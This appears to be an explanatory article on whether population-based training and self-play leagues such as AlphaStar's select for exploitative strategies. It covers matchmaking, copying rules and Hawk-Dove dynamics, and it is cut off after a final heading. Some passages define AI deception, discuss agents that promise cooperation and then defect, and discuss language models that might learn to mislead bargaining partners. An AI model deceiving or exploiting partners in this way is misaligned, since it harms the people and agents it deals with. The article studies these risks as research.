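# Whether population-based training and self-play leagues select for exploitative strategies

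## What are training populations and leagues, and what counts as exploitative?

Population-based training and self-play leagues are methods for training AI agents by having them play one another. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) to collect more. The other agents in a population are learning too, so a policy that beats its current opponents may lose to later ones. Researchers have used these methods to train strong players of backgammon, Go and StarCraft II, games in which one side wins and the other loses. The worry is that when agents trade, bargain or share a resource, where the outcome is not simply won or lost, training built around winning would favour agents that extort, deceive or harm the others. Biologists have studied a closely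 related problem since the 1970s in evolutionary game theory, where strategies also spread according to how they score against the strategies around them.

### Self-play, populations and leagues

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its own earlier versions. TD-Gammon, developed by IBM researchers in 1992, learned backgammon this way, and its opponent improved as it did. The drawback is that an agent can forget how to beat its earlier versions. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's paper on its StarCraft program, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one version favours rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and eventually rock returns. Fictitious self-play avoids this cycle by training the agent against a mixture of all its past versions.

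Many of those old versions are too weak to teach the learner anything. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which picks each past opponent with a probability based on how often the learner beats it. PFSP is an example of matchmaking, the rule that decides which agents play each other during training.

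Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used PBT to train 30 agents on Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each agent learned by playing with and against others of similar skill.

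The original paper, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), gives the copy step the misleading name "exploit". The term means only that a weak model replaces its weights with a copy of a better model's. It comes from reinforcement learning, which contrasts exploiting what one already knows with exploring something new. Several of the paper's experiments had no opponents. In one, 32 models learned to translate English into German, and a model that copied another did that model no harm.

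A league is a growing pool of current and frozen past agents that play against one another, often in different roles. The best-known example trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training twelve agents for 44 days and regularly adding frozen copies of them to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players. Some were main agents, meant to beat everyone, and others were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other members rather than to beat everyone. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

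Researchers use "population based training" loosely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the term to any training against a population of different policies. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) pits one agent against as many as 80 opponents that differ only in their random starting weights and never copy one another. A finding about "populations" may therefore concern only training against varied opponents, so arguments about which strategies spread by replacement don't automatically apply to it.

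### Three places where selection acts

Selection acts first on an agent's weights, through learning. Learning pushes the agent towards a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's learning this way. What an agent learns therefore depends heavily on matchmaking. An agent that meets only gullible opponents is likely to learn tricks that work on them.

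Copying changes how many agents play a certain way. It can also select for something other than what the agents are learning to maximise. In the Capture the Flag experiment, each agent learned from its own internal rewards, which were points it gave itself for events such as capturing a flag, while the copy step selected agents by whether their teams won.

After training, developers choose which agent to keep. The original PBT algorithm returns the member with the highest score. For AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, DeepMind instead sampled agents from the mixture of league members that was hardest to exploit, according to its earlier post on the project, *AlphaStar* (2019). An exploitative strategy can therefore be common in a population without appearing in the agent that developers keep. A rare one can still be selected if it scores highest on the chosen measure.

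*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) likens learning by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to a model's weights to reduce error, to the development of a single organism. It describes developers' and users' decisions about which models to copy or drop as closer to evolution. On this view, selection continues after training ends, because customers choose among finished products.

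### Two kinds of game

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a StarCraft match scored +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. In a mixed-motive game, players can gain together or at each other's expense. Hammond and colleagues say that virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive, although research on multi-agent learning long focused on pure cooperation or pure competition. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which individual incentives undermine the joint gain.

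The standard social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a common choice of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0 (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Both players would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection, but neither can bring about cooperation alone. Repeating the game changes this because players can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds. The classic example of such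 a strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move.

Hawk-Dove is a model of animals contesting a prize of value V. Hawks fight, at a cost C to the loser; Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives these payoffs to the player in the row:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
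|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | ½(V − C) | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Biologists ask of such a game which strategy would last. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), as Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, defines it, is one that a rare mutant cannot invade once nearly everybody has adopted it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to A when it meets B. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy M, one of two conditions holds:

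- E(S, S) > E(M, S), so the mutant does worse against the common type; or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M), so the mutant does equally well against the common type but worse in the rare meetings with its own kind.

Every ESS is a best response to itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is an equilibrium, but a mutant that always plays rock breaks even against both the original players and other mutants, so selection doesn't remove it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is an ESS, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 1 against each other.

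Hawk-Dove has a more interesting answer when fighting costs more than the prize is worth. A Hawk among Doves takes V where they take V/2, so Hawks spread. A Dove among Hawks gets 0, which beats their negative average, so Doves spread too. If h is the share of Hawks, the two types earn the same when

h · ½(V − C) + (1 − h) · V = (1 − h) · V/2,

which gives h = V/C. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through the case V = 2 and C = 10, where the population settles at 20% Hawks. The average payoff per contest is then 0.8, against 1 in a population made up only of Doves. So selection can hold aggression at a steady level that leaves everyone worse off, the aggressors included. With a prize larger than the cost of fighting, Hawks take over completely.

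### What counts as exploitative

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weak defence. Fairness is hard to judge from a training run, so it helps to define the term by payoffs, which are easy to record. An exploitative strategy is one that profits at another's expense, either by leaving a partner worse off than mutual cooperation would, as a Hawk does when it takes the whole prize from a Dove, or by targeting an opponent's particular mistakes, as the chess player does.

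Only the targeting of mistakes means much in a zero-sum game, where every win comes at the opponent's expense. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why good play protects a player there. Let R be the expected payoff to the first player. Strategies μ* and ν* form an equilibrium when

R(μ, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν) for all μ and ν.

The right-hand inequality guarantees that a first player who uses μ* gets at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of any other strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent could get against it than under equilibrium play.

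Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.25 per round, because it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. No opponent can average more, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. The opponent who always plays paper is more exploitable, with an exploitability of 1, because scissors would beat it every round.

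In a repeated game, an extortion strategy secures a larger share than the partner gets of any gain over mutual defection. Suppose an extortioner in the Prisoner's Dilemma averages about 3.7 points a round while its partner averages 1.9. The partner has gained 0.9 over mutual defection, and the extortioner three times as much. Yet the partner may be making no mistake, since giving in can be its best response to an extortioner that won't change its strategy. Philosophers would call this mutually beneficial exploitation, where both sides end up better off than with no deal but the terms are still unfair. The two also earn only 5.6 points a round between them, while two cooperators would earn 6. Better play completely solves a losing chess player's problem but does little for an extorted partner, so evidence from zero-sum games is a poor guide to what training does in mixed-motive ones.

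Spite means accepting a loss to inflict a larger loss on another agent, such as giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. An agent that maximizes only its own score would never do this. But Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting systems on performance relative to other agents turns one agent's loss into another's gain. In this example, the spiteful agent gains 2 points relative to a single rival. Among four agents, it gains nothing relative to the other three, since they also lose 1 point each on average. In a larger population, the others lose less than 1 point on average, so the spiteful agent falls behind.

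A deceptive strategy gains an advantage by causing another agent to hold a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception more strictly. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. This lets researchers test for deception in systems whose inner states they can't read with confidence.

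### Hard cases

A poker bluff is deceptive on that definition. The opponent who folds acts as though the bluffer's hand were strong, and would have called had the cards been visible. Whether the bluff is also exploitative depends on how the bluffer chose it. Suppose a player who holds either a winning hand or nothing makes a final bet equal to the pot. In equilibrium, one such bet in three is a bluff. The opponent then does equally well by calling or folding, and gains nothing from knowing the exact frequency. A player who bluffs more often than that because this particular opponent folds too much is exploiting a mistake.

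An early rush in StarCraft is an attack made before the opponent has built a proper defence. DeepMind reports that agents in the early AlphaStar league favoured such "cheesy" openings and dropped them as training went on. A rush that works only against unprepared opponents is exploitative because it targets a mistake, though only in the harmless sense that applies to chess. It is deceptive only if it depends on misleading the opponent, for example by hiding a building. A rush that also beat correct defence would be a strong opening rather than an exploitative one.

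Punishing a defector differs from exploitation because the punisher doesn't profit, though both leave the partner with less than mutual cooperation would. Against a constant defector, tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, compared with 3 a round for mutual cooperation, and it can never finish a match ahead of its partner. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, a single round can be indistinguishable from spite, and the test is whether the punishment stops once the partner cooperates. Hammond and colleagues accept that willingness to punish is critical to cooperation in many contexts, but consider vengefulness a crude way to support it.

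Lastly, an agent may promise to cooperate and then defect. If the partner believed the promise, the agent gets 5, the partner gets 0, and the strategy is both deceptive and exploitative. If the partner ignores all messages, it forms no false belief and so is not deceived, though the defection may do the same damage. If the agent meant to keep its promise and later switched, it broke the promise but deceived no one when making it. A transcript showing a broken promise is not enough to distinguish these cases.

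### Three different claims

People who say that competitive training breeds exploiters may mean that it produces exploitative behaviour in the training game. This claim is the easiest to check because the payoffs and moves are recorded.

The claim that training selects for exploitative strategies may also mean that it produces agents that others can exploit. To test this, someone has to look for weaknesses. In the Capture the Flag study, two professional games testers played a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and even then won only 25% of games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's ranked matches, played under anonymous accounts, measured its strength but did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. An agent can be exploitable without exploiting anyone, as when it always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Czempin and Gleave expect agents trained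 in games with joint gains to be easier to exploit, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that an attacker can abuse.

The most worrying claim is that training produces agents disposed to exploit others outside the training game. Hammond and colleagues use "disposition" for a trait that can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal but affects how the agent pursues it. They distinguish this from a capability, since an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. Defection in a training game is weak evidence of a disposition, because the payoffs there may reward defection and the same agent might cooperate under others. Only tests in new settings, with new partners and incentives, can show whether the agent has the disposition. The answer will probably differ between kinds of system. A StarCraft agent cannot use its rushes in any other activity, whereas a language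 model that has learned to mislead a bargaining partner does so through language, which it also uses in nearly everything else it does.

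## What does league matchmaking reward?

Matchmaking largely determines which strategies training rewards. In AlphaStar's 2019 league, for example, which later StarCraft projects built on, all agents trained to win, though main agents could also earn a bonus for following openings from human games. Exploiters differed from main agents chiefly in whom they played, when a frozen copy of them joined the league, and whether they then had to restart training.

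### The roles in AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and fight on a map they can only partly see. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units. Vinyals and colleagues gave each race one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Every agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained by reinforcement learning against opponents chosen according to its role.

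| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% PFSP against forgotten players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **Main exploiter** | Main agents only | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| **League exploiter** | PFSP against all past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every copy |

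Self-play here means games between the latest main agents. A forgotten player is a past main agent that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong past exploiters, the main agent also uses the remaining 15% for self-play. A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents plays their earlier versions half the time, because these are easier to beat and so easier to learn from.

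When an exploiter restarts, it goes back to imitating human play. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) calculates that main exploiters restarted about once a day and league exploiters every two days on average. That leaves little time to become good at the whole game, but a main exploiter doesn't need to. It plays only against main agents, so one strategy they can't counter is enough. Its frozen copy then stays in the league, and main agents keep playing against it until they can counter it. Because main agents never restart, they have to stay able to counter old strategies while they learn to counter new ones.

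No agent in this league copied a stronger agent's weights, so matchmaking could shape the agents only through what they learned.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Under PFSP, a learner that wins a share x_B of its games against past opponent B meets B again with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. AlphaStar used two versions of the function f:

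- The hard weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours opponents that usually beat the learner. A larger p concentrates more games on the hardest of them.
- The balanced weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time.

Take a learner that wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three opponents. With p = 2, the hard weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. The balanced weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which add up to 0.43. Dividing each weight by its total gives the share of games against each opponent:

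| | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | Opponent it beats 50% of the time | Opponent it beats 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform sampling** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Hard weighting, p = 2** | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| **Balanced weighting** | 21% | 58% | 21% |

AlphaStar used the hard weighting by default. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source version of the league, squares the weights in this way when a main agent faces strong past exploiters.

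Vinyals and colleagues chose the hard weighting because an agent that maximises its average win rate may be easy to exploit. In a pool of nine ordinary opponents and one exploiter, a policy that wins 80% of its games against the ordinary opponents and none against the exploiter averages 72%, while a policy that wins 65% against everyone averages 65%. Uniform sampling therefore rewards the first policy, even though anyone who copies the exploiter's plan will beat it every time.

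Under the hard weighting with p = 2, a learner with that hole meets the exploiter in about 74% of its games. Its average win rate falls to 21%, and the policy that wins 65% against everyone becomes a much better choice. The hard weighting thus approximates a different goal, making the worst result as good as possible. It is only an approximation because once the learner does equally well against everyone, the weights even out, and it can gain a little by neglecting the exploiter again.

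Under the hard weighting, a weak learner also wastes games on opponents it has no chance of beating. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used the balanced weighting, which resembles the skill-based matching in Capture the Flag.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles in a simplified league with one map and one race. They rated main agents by Elo, a scale on which a larger gap between two players predicts a more one-sided result. Main agents reached about 1540 without exploiters, 1693 with main exploiters in the league, and 1824 with league exploiters as well. Across the same three setups, a second score, which measures how well a league's best mixture of players does against another league's best mixture, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

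Those gains are large, but the Elo test favored the full league. Of its 57 test opponents, 20 were early league exploiters from AlphaStar's own training and 20 were early main agents. Some of the last gain may come from practice against that kind of opponent. The other 17 were a fairer test because each followed a strategy the researchers had picked by hand and was trained without exploiters.

In the full training run, main exploiters became less successful over time, while main agents improved against the 17 hand-picked strategies. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' success could also have fallen because they became worse at finding weaknesses that were still there.

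Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found evidence that a main agent can still have a very bad match-up when its exploiters are already failing. They re-ran AlphaStar's method for ten days with less computing power, and the exploiters again became less effective. Yet the resulting main agent won only 1% of its games against its worst opponent among the agents in its own league and a rival one. The rival league's greater overall strength probably accounts for part of that result.

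AlphaStar's public matches support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues note that Grandmaster players easily beat it with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base early in the game. A cannon rush was among the 17 strategies that Vinyals and colleagues used to check robustness, so improvement against the set as a whole evidently did not remove every weakness.

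Huang and colleagues suspect that an exploiter starting from human play has too much to search once the main agent is strong. Their system, ROA-Star, narrows the search by assigning each exploiter one human build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) and rewarding the exploiter for following it. Some exploiters start from the main agent's latest weights and refine a build order that the main agent already wins with. Others start from the imitation agent and try build orders that the main agent rarely manages to carry out.

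In five-day runs, the main agent's win rate against its worst opponent was 6% with AlphaStar's original exploiters, 12% when exploiters received random build orders, and 21% with these targeted assignments. In the ten-day comparison, the complete system, which also trained agents to scout and to predict the opponent's strategy, reached 44%, while AlphaStar's method reached 1%. The main agents' average win rates were much closer, at 84% and 70%, so the average alone would have hidden most of the difference in robustness.

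After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 matches against each of three professionals. It led at first, then lost ground as they tried more strategies, and finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, also describe counter-strategies as harder to find the longer a league trains. Their remedy is to give the exploiter access to its target's own judgement of the game. After each move, the exploiter earns

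R − αγ · max Q,

where R is the ordinary reward, Q is the target's estimate of how well each of its possible replies will turn out, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how much the estimate counts. The exploiter therefore gains by steering into positions that its target rates as bad, and it need not wait for the end of the game to learn whether a move helped.

In Connect Four, this exploiter learned much faster than a standard one, even though the target's estimates were imperfect. In a boxing game, it beat an agent rewarded only for winning but lost to one rewarded for every punch that landed. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the altered reward may change which strategy is best, but they accept this because they use that reward only to train exploiters, not the main agent.

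These experiments show that a league rewards its two roles for different things. Exploiters succeed by beating particular agents quickly, even if every other player could beat them. Main agents do best when they have no terrible match-ups, though a league can train away only the weaknesses its exploiters can find. League training does produce exploitative strategies, meaning ones that target mistakes, but mainly in practice partners that developers have no reason to release.

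### When a league settles on one plan

A league can include exploiters and still end up with very few strategies. Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league with one main agent and four exploiters, all playing the Zerg race, at about a thirtieth of the original training speed. They repeated the experiment several times. Within days, the main agent had settled on one of two early attacks, a rush with cheap Zerglings or a push with sturdier Roaches.

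DeepMind had described how this can happen. An agent tends to practise the strategies that are easier to improve and drop the rest, which then look even worse without practice. Exploiters are supposed to counter this by beating agents that do it, but in the smaller league an exploiter that restarted could hardly catch up with the main agent in the time it had.

Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters different starting points. They prepared six imitation agents, each tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as attacking immediately with workers. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so that it started slightly weaker than its target but close enough to catch up.

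In week-long comparisons, these exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The main agents trained against them were clearly stronger, though the league as a whole was only slightly better. This supports the idea that varied exploiters make main agents more robust even when the exploiters aren't especially strong.

Letting an exploiter inherit another's weights brings back a form of copying. Han and colleagues tried a version in which exploiters always continued from whichever predecessor had done best against the main agent. They found that if the training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with nearly the same strategy joined the league in quick succession and disrupted the main agent's learning.

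A varied league can still produce an agent with little variety in its play. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's public Zerg-versus-Zerg matches and found that it relied on the same four unit types every time. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since a single plan can be robust if nothing beats it.

### Does prioritised sampling beat plain self-play?

Main agents in AlphaStar spent at least 35% of their games on self-play, and results from Vinyals and colleagues suggest why. In their simplified league without exploiters, self-play alone reached an Elo of 1519, and an equal mix of self-play and PFSP reached 1540. Judged by Elo alone, adding PFSP to self-play seemed to help only slightly. PFSP on its own reached 1273, and uniform sampling of past opponents reached 1143.

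Agents trained by self-play alone forgot more about how to beat their past versions than agents trained on a mix of self-play and games against past players. Vinyals and colleagues tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training. The average was 46% for self-play alone and 71% for the mix. Self-play made agents improve quickly, while games against past players kept old strategies from working again.

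*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods on simulated drones. One drone tries to keep a second within three metres and inside its field of view, while the second tries to escape from sight. Each role received the same amount of experience under three methods, none of which used exploiters: plain self-play, uniform sampling of past opponents, and a form of PFSP that chose opponents mostly in proportion to how often the learner failed against them.

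Plain self-play had the best average for both pursuers and evaders when the drones faced opponents from all three methods. Prioritised pursuers kept their targets in view more than uniformly trained ones against every group of learned evaders. Which of those two methods produced better evaders depended on the pursuer they faced.

The drones trained by plain self-play also lost earlier skills. In two runs, the pursuer from the middle of training kept a fixed evader from the same stage in view 73% and 71% of the time. The final pursuer kept that same evader in view only 54% and 43% of the time. It kept its current training partner in view 91% and 79% of the time, so testing only the latest pair would have missed the decline.

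The ranking changed again against an outside opponent, a simple scripted pursuer. It kept evaders from plain self-play in view 12% of the time, compared with 6% for uniform sampling and 5% for PFSP. All three evaders did well, and each method had only two training runs, so the gaps are weak evidence on their own. Still, the self-play evaders did worst against this pursuer despite having the best average against learned ones.

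Ananda Kumar (2026) found a much sharper version of this trade-off in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, which trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the wrong card without a defence loses. The league chose 70% of opponents by the balanced weighting and 30% uniformly, and it added a frozen copy of the learner every 10,000 games. As these copies accumulated, most agents came to play largely against earlier versions of themselves.

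One training recipe had a single setting changed to prevent this. In 40% of matchmaking decisions, the only candidates were fixed opponents, such as a random player, a rule-based bot and agents from an earlier stage of training. Agents trained this way did better than those from any other recipe against all four outsiders in the evaluation. Two of the outsiders were language models, which won 7.3% of their games against these agents and 14.8% against agents from the otherwise identical recipe. But in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, the three trained with more fixed opponents finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

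Those three agents were snapshots from a single training run, so chance may have affected the results. But the same training recipe did best against four very different outside opponents, which makes a fluke less likely. Ananda Kumar suggests that training against copies of itself makes an agent good at beating strong players with similar strategies, whereas training against fixed opponents prepares it for unfamiliar play. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the share of fixed opponents.

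The weighting formula also had limited control over the games. Balanced weighting favours opponents that the learner beats half the time, yet learners in five of the runs were winning 66% to 82% of their games late in training. Old copies and simple bots were often too weak to offer an even match, and the formula could only choose from opponents in the pool. The learner also always moved first, which is an advantage in this game, so the runs with win rates near 66% were more evenly matched than those rates suggest.

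### Cycles and the choice of a winner

All these comparisons depend on how researchers rank agents, which is harder when strategies beat one another in a cycle. Vinyals and colleagues counted such cycles in AlphaStar's league, requiring each agent to win at least 70% of its games against the next one in the cycle. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 with only main agents.

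Cycles that included an exploiter outnumbered cycles among main agents alone by about 15,000 to 1. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but that explains only a small part of the gap. If a third of the players were main agents, which roughly fits the copying schedule, trios with an exploiter would outnumber trios of main agents by only about 26 to 1. The difference between the two ratios is strong evidence that the roles produced different kinds of player. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while exploiters behaved much more like moves in rock-paper-scissors.

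A single rating cannot record such circles. Ananda Kumar, who credits David Balduzzi and colleagues with proving this point in 2018, uses a standard formula in which agent i beats agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)),

where r_i and r_j are their ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. The best the formula can do is to give all three the same rating, which predicts that every game between them is a coin toss. An agent's weakness against one particular opponent disappears into its average.

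Among the top 20 card-playing agents, 15% of trios formed a circle, in which each agent beat one of the others and lost to the third. Random results would produce circles in 25% of trios, and some of the observed circles probably come from match-ups too close to call. Others clearly do not, because in 26 of the 190 pairings among these agents, the lower-rated agent won by more than chance would explain.

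In a tournament of 50 agents, counting match-ups won instead of games won changed which agent came first. The top-rated agent won 58.5% of its games but lost its match-ups with 11 of the 49 others. Another agent won 57.0% of its games but lost just two match-ups. The top-rated agent's win rate ranged from 37% against its hardest opponent to 76% against its easiest, while the other agent's ranged from 49% to 70%.

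The two agents learned under the same matchmaking formula, but they had first learned to imitate different agents and had different opponents in their pools. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Whatever the cause, a developer who picked the agent with the highest rating would have kept the one that owed more of its success to crushing weak opponents.

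## How does the rule for copying winners change what spreads?

No agent in AlphaStar's league copied another's weights, so strategies spread there only through learning. In population-based training, a weak agent can also replace its whole strategy with a stronger agent's. Which strategies spread then depends on how developers decide which agent is stronger. Even with the same agents, game and payoffs, one copying rule can keep a mixture of strategies while another fills the population with aggressive agents.

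### The copy step

PBT began as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns, such as the size of each learning step. In the original version by Jaderberg and colleagues, every member of the population repeats a loop:

1. **Train.** The member updates its weights by ordinary learning under its current hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** The algorithm measures the member's score. In the game experiments, this was its reward over the last ten episodes.
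3. **Copy.** Once the member has trained for long enough since its last change, the algorithm compares it with others. If it does badly, it takes over a better member's weights and hyperparameters.
4. **Perturb.** A member that has just copied alters its new hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and goes back to training.

The score used to decide which models to copy can differ from what learning maximises, as in Capture the Flag. For the translation models, that score was a standard measure of translation quality that ordinary training usually can't optimise directly.

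Jaderberg and colleagues used three copying rules, in populations of 10 to 80:

| Rule | Which members copy | Which member they copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Truncation** | The bottom 20% by score | A random member of the top 20% |
| **Binary tournament** | Any member that scores lower than a randomly chosen rival | That rival |
| **T-test selection** | Any member that scores lower than a randomly chosen rival, if the gap over ten episodes is statistically significant | That rival |

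Truncation worked slightly better than the tournament for image generators and has remained a common choice, though the fraction replaced varies. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the bottom 25% by default.

Copying also spreads what an agent gained by luck. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as a benefit, because when one agent finds something useful by chance while exploring, the others soon inherit it. But in a game against other agents, a score over ten episodes depends partly on which opponents the agent faced. An agent that happened to face easily exploited opponents could be copied for tricks that don't work against any others.

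What spreads also depends on what gets copied together. Each image generator in the PBT experiments trained against a rival network that tried to tell its images from real ones. The algorithm copied the two networks as a pair and scored them by the quality of the images. A generator that won by damaging its rival's learning would have gained nothing from this rule, since bad images would have lowered the pair's score.

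### Copying by rank

*A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) tests whether common selection rules lead a population to the right mixture of two strategies that ought to coexist. In its Hawk-Dove game, the population is infinite and each agent plays either Hawk or Dove against everyone. The evolutionarily stable mixture is 7/12 Hawks, or about 58%. Although the payoffs never change, most of the rules produced cycles, chaos or a population that settled on the wrong mixture.

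With truncation, the outcome depends on the share of the population that the rule replaces in each generation. Tiňo, Chong and Yao (2012), in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*, give formulas for truncation and tournament selection, and the one for truncation leads to these results in the same game:

| Share replaced | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Up to 33% | The share of Hawks cycles |
| 34–41% | Chaos, with irregular swings that never repeat |
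| 42–50% | Mostly all Hawks |

Let p be the share of Hawks and γ the share of the population replaced each generation. Below 58% Hawks, every Hawk outscores every Dove, so Hawks fill the top of the ranking and Doves the bottom. As long as p is between γ and 1 − γ, the share of Hawks rises to p + γ in the next generation. Above 58%, the ranking flips and the share falls to p − γ.

With γ = 20%, the fraction PBT uses, a population that starts with 50% Hawks alternates between 50% and 70% forever. A cycle like this needs both points to lie between γ and 1 − γ, so it can't last once γ exceeds a third. The population doesn't settle because truncation uses only the order of the scores. Even near the stable mixture, where Hawks and Doves earn almost the same, a fifth of the population switches at every step. In the standard model of evolutionary game theory, a strategy grows in proportion to its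 advantage, so the changes shrink as the advantage does and the population can settle.

The takeover by Hawks has a similar cause. Suppose the population has 57% Hawks and the rule replaces the bottom 45%. The Doves make up the other 43% and score slightly less than the Hawks, so one round of copying removes every Dove and leaves none to copy later. This can happen only when the rule replaces more than the Doves' share at the stable mixture, which is 5/12 (41.7%), so the takeovers begin at 42%.

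So truncation doesn't particularly favour aggression. It tends to wipe out whichever strategy is rarer. In the earlier example with a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 10, the stable mixture is 20% Hawks. If that population had 22% Hawks, replacing the bottom quarter would remove all the Hawks instead.

With PBT's 20% cutoff, the Hawk share in Ficici and colleagues' game swings by 20 percentage points around the stable mixture and averages somewhere between 48% and 68% over a cycle, so Hawks don't take over. But the agent that training produces depends on when training stops, because PBT returns the member with the highest score. That member is a Hawk when Hawks make up 50% of the population and a Dove when they make up 70%.

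The share of Hawks doesn't settle under the binary tournament either. When Hawks are rarer than in the stable mixture, a Dove becomes a Hawk if its randomly chosen rival is one, so the share of Hawks goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)². When Hawks are more common than that, a Hawk stays a Hawk only if its rival is also one, so the share goes to p². Starting from 50%, it goes to 75%, 56%, 81%, 65%, 43% and 67%, then keeps moving between 34% and 83%. The share would probably swing less under t-test selection, since two strategies that earn nearly the same seldom differ significantly over ten episodes.

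Of the alternatives to the standard model that Ficici and colleagues tested, only Boltzmann selection could reach the stable mixture, and only when selection was weak. Boltzmann selection gives higher scorers more copies, and an adjustable setting controls how strongly it favors them.

Tiňo and colleagues proved that, under truncation and tournament selection, an infinite population need not follow the same path as a finite one, however large. A finite population can land exactly on the stable mixture, stay for a while and then get knocked off. In the infinite model, a population exactly on the mixture never leaves, while one right beside it jumps away at once. The precise cycles and the chaos are therefore unreliable predictions for 30 or 80 agents.

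The overshoot occurs because several agents can switch at once. If six out of 30 do, the share of Hawks moves by 20 percentage points. In PBT, each member copies when it is ready, so the first few switches can erase a small advantage before the others follow. Swings in PBT should therefore be milder than those in the models, though scores averaged over past episodes lag behind the current population and would preserve some of the swing.

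### Copying whoever won the match

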